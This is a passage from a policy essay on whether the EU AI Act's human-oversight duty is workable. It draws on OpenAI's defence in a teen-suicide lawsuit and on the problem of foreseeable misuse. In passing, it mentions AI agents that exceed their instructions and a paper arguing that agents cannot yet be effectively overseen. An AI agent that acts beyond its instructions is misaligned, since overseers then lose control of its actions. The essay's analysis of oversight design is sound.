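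OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the teenager had misused the chatbot, broken its terms of service and ignored its suggestions to seek help, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025). The company also denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company said the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he first used it.

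The 100 messages support OpenAI's argument that it gave warnings. They also make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen such use, much as the 23 recorded strikeouts did for Tesla in the Florida case. In October 2025, OpenAI itself estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which also suggests that such use is foreseeable. With 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million people a week. Foreseeability doesn't settle whether the chatbot caused this death.

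*Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia article from March 2026, describes the lawsuit as ongoing, so the misuse argument is OpenAI's position and not a court's finding. A ruling would also have little direct bearing on Article 14, because this is an American case about a consumer chatbot. Nobody had been assigned to oversee the system, and the user was also the person harmed. The case is more relevant to how far terms of service can protect a provider from responsibility for predictable behaviour. California's standard jury instructions on defective design, like the EU rules, refer to reasonably foreseeable misuse.

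### Can the duty work?

The strongest argument that the duty is unworkable is that providers need to know the setting to comply with Article 14. The provider of a hiring tool can choose a one-day hold because it knows what a rejection is and how long a vacancy stays open. A chatbot company doesn't know whether the next request will concern a job, a loan or a school place, so it can't judge how much time or what expertise an overseer needs. It could produce a huge list of misuses that no overseer would read, or a short one that an authority would find inadequate after the first accident. The easiest solution would be for the manual to exclude every high-risk use, which would end the provider's duty without stopping those uses.

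This argument is stronger for AI agents. If *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* is right that current agents don't meet the conditions for effective oversight, a provider can't comply by improving its list of foreseeable misuses. For some products, the duty would amount to a ban that legislators never openly debated.

The strongest argument that the duty is workable starts from the fact that neither Article 9 nor Article 14 demands a complete list of misuses. They require providers to deal with the risks that arise under foreseeable misuse, and Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce. A provider can therefore group thousands of misuses by the harm they cause and choose measures that work for the whole group. For example, requiring a person to approve any message that ends someone's application before the system sends it would cover bulk rejection, a misunderstood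 score and an agent that exceeds its instructions.

The duty also applies only to high-risk systems, so the provider can concentrate on harms in the areas listed in Annex III, such as losing a job or being refused credit. Large providers already classify millions of conversations, which gives them far better evidence of misuse than the makers of presses or infusion pumps had. If a company can't explain how anyone would oversee its product in recruitment, it is reasonable to expect the company to stop advertising it for that use.

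The duty seems more workable where the provider controls the action. The provider can make an agent wait for approval before sending a rejection, whatever led to it, and a business customer can assign someone to review the request. The duty is much less workable where the product only produces text. No approval step in a free chatbot will stop a recruiter from reading a ranking there and rejecting the applicants by email. The provider could make the chatbot refuse to rank applicants, but that would restrict the product rather than provide human oversight.
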